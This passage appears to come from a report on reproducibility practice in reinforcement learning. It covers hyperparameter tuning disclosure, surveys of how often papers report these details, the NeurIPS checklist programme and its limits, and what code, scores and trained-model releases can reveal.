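| Selection rule | Highest mean return over the last 100 training episodes |
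| Tuning seeds | 0 to 4, never reused for the final results |
| Baseline | TRPO from the same library, with 50 trials over its own listed ranges and the same seeds and selection rule |
| Earlier experiments | About 60 informal PPO runs, which the team used to choose the ranges |

The team trained 600 agents and based its results on 40 of them. If it had left TRPO at its default settings, the first table would look the same, and readers could not tell that the comparison was biased.

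Papers should also report the number of tuning seeds. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports 10,000 simulated experiments that chose hyperparameters on two of six tasks and then tested them on all six with 250 seeds. The conclusions varied a lot even with 100 tuning seeds per configuration, and more with three.

Eimer and colleagues turned these items into a form with blanks for the tuning method, search space, budget and list of tuning seeds. The form also has checkboxes for whether the algorithms use the same ranges and whether the released code includes the tuning. The recommended minimum is five tuning seeds. Omi and colleagues would add the hyperparameters that affect the score most, so that readers know which to tune first.

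### How often papers report these details

McFadden and colleagues counted how many papers meet such standards. They searched three databases, kept papers that had appeared in leading venues or received more than ten citations a year, and ended up with 66 from 2018 to 2025. Two reviewers assessed each paper.

| Item | Complete | Partial | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the environment | 40.9% | 53.0% | 6.1% |
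| Hyperparameters | 31.8% | 36.4% | 31.8% |
| Several runs, with analysis of their spread | 33.3% | 9.1% | 57.6% |
| Evidence that learning had levelled off | 28.8% | 28.8% | 42.4% |

These figures are probably generous. The reviewers agreed on 81.5% of their initial judgements, and where the evidence stayed ambiguous they chose the verdict more favourable to the paper. Their minimum list of hyperparameters covers the algorithm, network, optimiser and training procedure, but not the search space, number of trials or tuning of baselines. If the list included these, the pass rate would probably be below 31.8%.

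Security is a young application of reinforcement learning, and researchers there often build their own environments, so the rates may not apply to Atari or MuJoCo. Counts for those areas are harder to find. Omi and colleagues compared what eight earlier large studies of offline learning had released. Seven had published their training code, but only two had published each policy's score together with its settings, and none had released all its trained models. For five of the eight, they had to work out the number of trained policies from the described set-up, and for two they could not establish it. The eight studies examined how to evaluate algorithms, so their authors probably took more care than most.

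### The NeurIPS programme

In 2017, Henderson and colleagues recommended that papers report all hyperparameters, implementation details and evaluation methods, for baselines as well as new algorithms. Joelle Pineau, a co-author, launched the first reproducibility challenge at a machine learning conference, ICLR, in 2018. A checklist followed late that year at NeurIPS, another main conference. After a trial with accepted papers, NeurIPS made it compulsory for every submission in 2019.

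Pineau and colleagues describe the 2019 programme, which combined the checklist with another round of the challenge and a code release policy. Authors had to indicate whether they reported the range of hyperparameters they had considered, the method for choosing the best configuration and all the final hyperparameter values. Other items covered the exact number of evaluation runs, error bars and computing infrastructure.

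NeurIPS expected code for papers that tested a new algorithm, but only after acceptance, and it did not enforce this. It also allowed authors to release a reimplementation instead of the code that produced the published results. A reimplementation can help other researchers use the method, but it may lack a detail that the original score depended on.

About 40% of NeurIPS submissions included code, according to their authors, and 74.4% of accepted papers did by the final version, up from under 50% the year before. ICML, which promised to consider code when deciding on papers, reached 67% in 2019. The NeurIPS increase is encouraging, but there was no control group, and researchers were already becoming more willing to share code.

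Code accompanied the paper in 5,298 reviews. The reviewer looked at it in 2,255 of these and found it useful in 1,315. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for judging a paper. Papers that answered "yes" to checklist questions tended to have higher acceptance rates, but this may be because careful teams write better papers. Pineau and colleagues say they had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of the work. The best evidence they cite for checklists comes from medicine, where the CONSORT reporting guidelines made reports of clinical trials more complete.

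NeurIPS (2021) introduced a broader checklist that took some of its wording directly from the earlier one. NeurIPS (2026) still requires a completed checklist. The reproducibility challenge also became an official track of the conference that year, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announcement. This gives reruns of published work a more prestigious outlet than before.

### What a "yes" can leave out

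Authors fill in the checklist themselves, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" with an optional short justification. In the current guidelines, NeurIPS asks whether they specified "all the training details (e.g., data splits, hyperparameters, how they were chosen)". This is vaguer than the 2019 wording, which mentioned the range of values. Neither version includes a question about the number of trials or how the team tuned its baselines.

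A team could therefore tune its method over 200 trials, run the baseline at default settings, report every final hyperparameter value and truthfully answer "yes". The item on computing resources comes closest to exposing this, because NeurIPS asks whether the whole project, including failed experiments, took more compute than the reported experiments. In the invented PPO study, that answer would reveal the 600 runs that preceded the 40 reported ones, but not which algorithm had been tuned.

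Other conferences and journals use stricter forms. The checklist attached to *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026) has an item on the selection criterion for each hyperparameter and the number and range of values tried "during development of the paper", which covers informal experiments. The form also allows "partial" as an answer, which its authors gave for their description of the computing infrastructure.

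NeurIPS tells authors that a justified "no" on its checklist is generally not grounds for rejection, and gives the example of omitting error bars because they would take too much computation. But the checklist completed for *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) includes a warning that a "no" on reproducibility "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". The paper's answer was "yes", with references to its algorithms, environments, pseudocode and hyperparameters. That is a proper answer, but a paper could give the same one without explaining how its hyperparameters were tuned.

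Pineau and colleagues listed the accuracy of authors' checklist answers as an open question. They checked only the answers about code. When authors reported supplying code with the submission, at least one reviewer confirmed this in 71.5% of cases. In some of the other cases, reviewers may have missed a link. Authors also seem to have used "not applicable" broadly. They chose it for error bars in 36% of the 2019 submissions, although only 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject.

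Independent checking is feasible for the simpler checklist items. Wielinga's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, compared the answers of five human annotators with those of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash on about 80 NeurIPS papers. The model did best on items such as experimental details and worse on subjective ones, on which the annotators also disagreed more. It sometimes answered "no" on error bars and computing resources because that information was in a separate file it was not given. Wielinga removed the authors' own answers before testing, so the thesis does not show how truthful those answers were.

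### What each kind of release can expose

A hyperparameter table describes an experiment, whereas code, scores and trained models let other people test the description. Each catches different errors.

| Release | Can expose | Cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter table | Unsuitable settings, short training, an old task version | Code that departs from the table |
| Training and test code | Undocumented details, unusual time limits, generous scoring | Lucky seeds, unless somebody reruns it |
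| Results of every tuning trial | Unequal tuning, a lucky winning configuration | Experiments the team never logged |
| Score of every run | Failed runs, misleading averages, narrow error bars | Generous test rules, runs left out of the file |
| Trained models | Scoring errors, sensitivity to test rules | Whether a second training run would do as well |

Per-run scores are not always enough to reveal a flawed evaluation. CURL had 20 runs per game on Atari 100k, but each score was the best of ten evaluations. The full list of scores would have looked normal, so readers needed the test code or the trained agents to find the problem.

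Per-run scores are more useful for statistical questions. Agarwal and colleagues published theirs alongside the rliable library, so anyone can try another aggregate metric or draw small samples to see how often a conclusion changes, without thousands of new training runs.

The JumpStart release contains the training and test code as well as the policies, so researchers can retest the policies without retraining them if a later version of an environment changes the scores. Omi and colleagues also included the datasets they had excluded from their analysis, so others can check whether the exclusions affected the rankings. The main weakness is that the search ran each configuration once, so the corpus contains far more information about hyperparameters than about seeds.

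Incomplete code can seriously hinder reproduction. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, includes a case in which the original team had released no scoring script and the agent's result differed from the published one. It is hard to tell whether such a mismatch comes from the new scoring code or from the original claim.

Publishing seeds helps with the narrower problem of confirming that the released code produced the released model. The *GzDRL* team checked that networks trained with the same seed matched by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from the weights. If a team publishes such a hash, outsiders with matching hardware and software can rerun the code with the same seeds and check that they get the same hash.

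Some recent papers release most of this. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compared ways of using an existing controller to help an agent learn. They gave each method the same number of tuning trials and ran 100 seeds on three tasks and 50 on the fourth, citing memory limits. They released their code, the settings for each task and method, and the raw results. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) lists its seeds individually, labels unplanned analyses as exploratory, and comes with an archive of training records and saved models.

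### Costs and closed laboratories

Storage is rarely a good reason not to release trained agents. The archive for *Auditability Is Not One Property* has 584 files and takes up 4.7 GB. The PPO networks in the model table have about 11,000 weights in total, or roughly 45 kB per run, so all 600 agents from that experiment would take about 27 MB, well within the 100 MB NeurIPS allows for supplementary material. A DQN agent for Atari has about 1.7 million weights, but five runs on each of 57 games would still need only about 2 GB. The team should also save the running averages it used to rescale observations, because the policy will not work properly without them.

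Preparing code takes more effort. Someone has to remove private paths, list the dependencies, write instructions and check that the program runs on another machine. For anonymous review, authors also have to strip out anything that identifies them and restore it later. Even with perfect code, anyone who wants to rerun the training has to pay for the computing. Pineau and colleagues report this cost as a common objection to code policies, along with confidential data, proprietary software and the risk that people will copy mistakes instead of reimplementing the method.

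The last objection has some merit. If every team runs the same program, a bug in it will appear in every result, and a fresh implementation might reveal it. But comparing the two programs is much easier when the original is available.

Company laboratories often have commercial reasons to keep code private. In 2019, industry authors were less likely than academics to provide code at submission, but many added it after acceptance. Their acceptance rate was higher than that of academic authors, so the policy evidently did not shut them out. Current NeurIPS code guidelines allow programs that depend on special hardware or paid software, as long as the unavailable part is not the algorithm the paper proposes. The checklist goes further and accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer.

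A laboratory that withholds its code can still publish both tables, pseudocode, the score of every run and results on a public benchmark. It can also let outsiders query a hosted model, so they can check the reported performance but not the training. Conferences could reasonably require everyone to report per-run scores, since these scores reveal little about the method.

Some errors are very hard to find without the code. Engstrom and colleagues could test the undocumented additions in PPO's implementation only because OpenAI had published its code. With just the paper and a list of hyperparameters, other researchers would probably still credit the clipping rule with most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.
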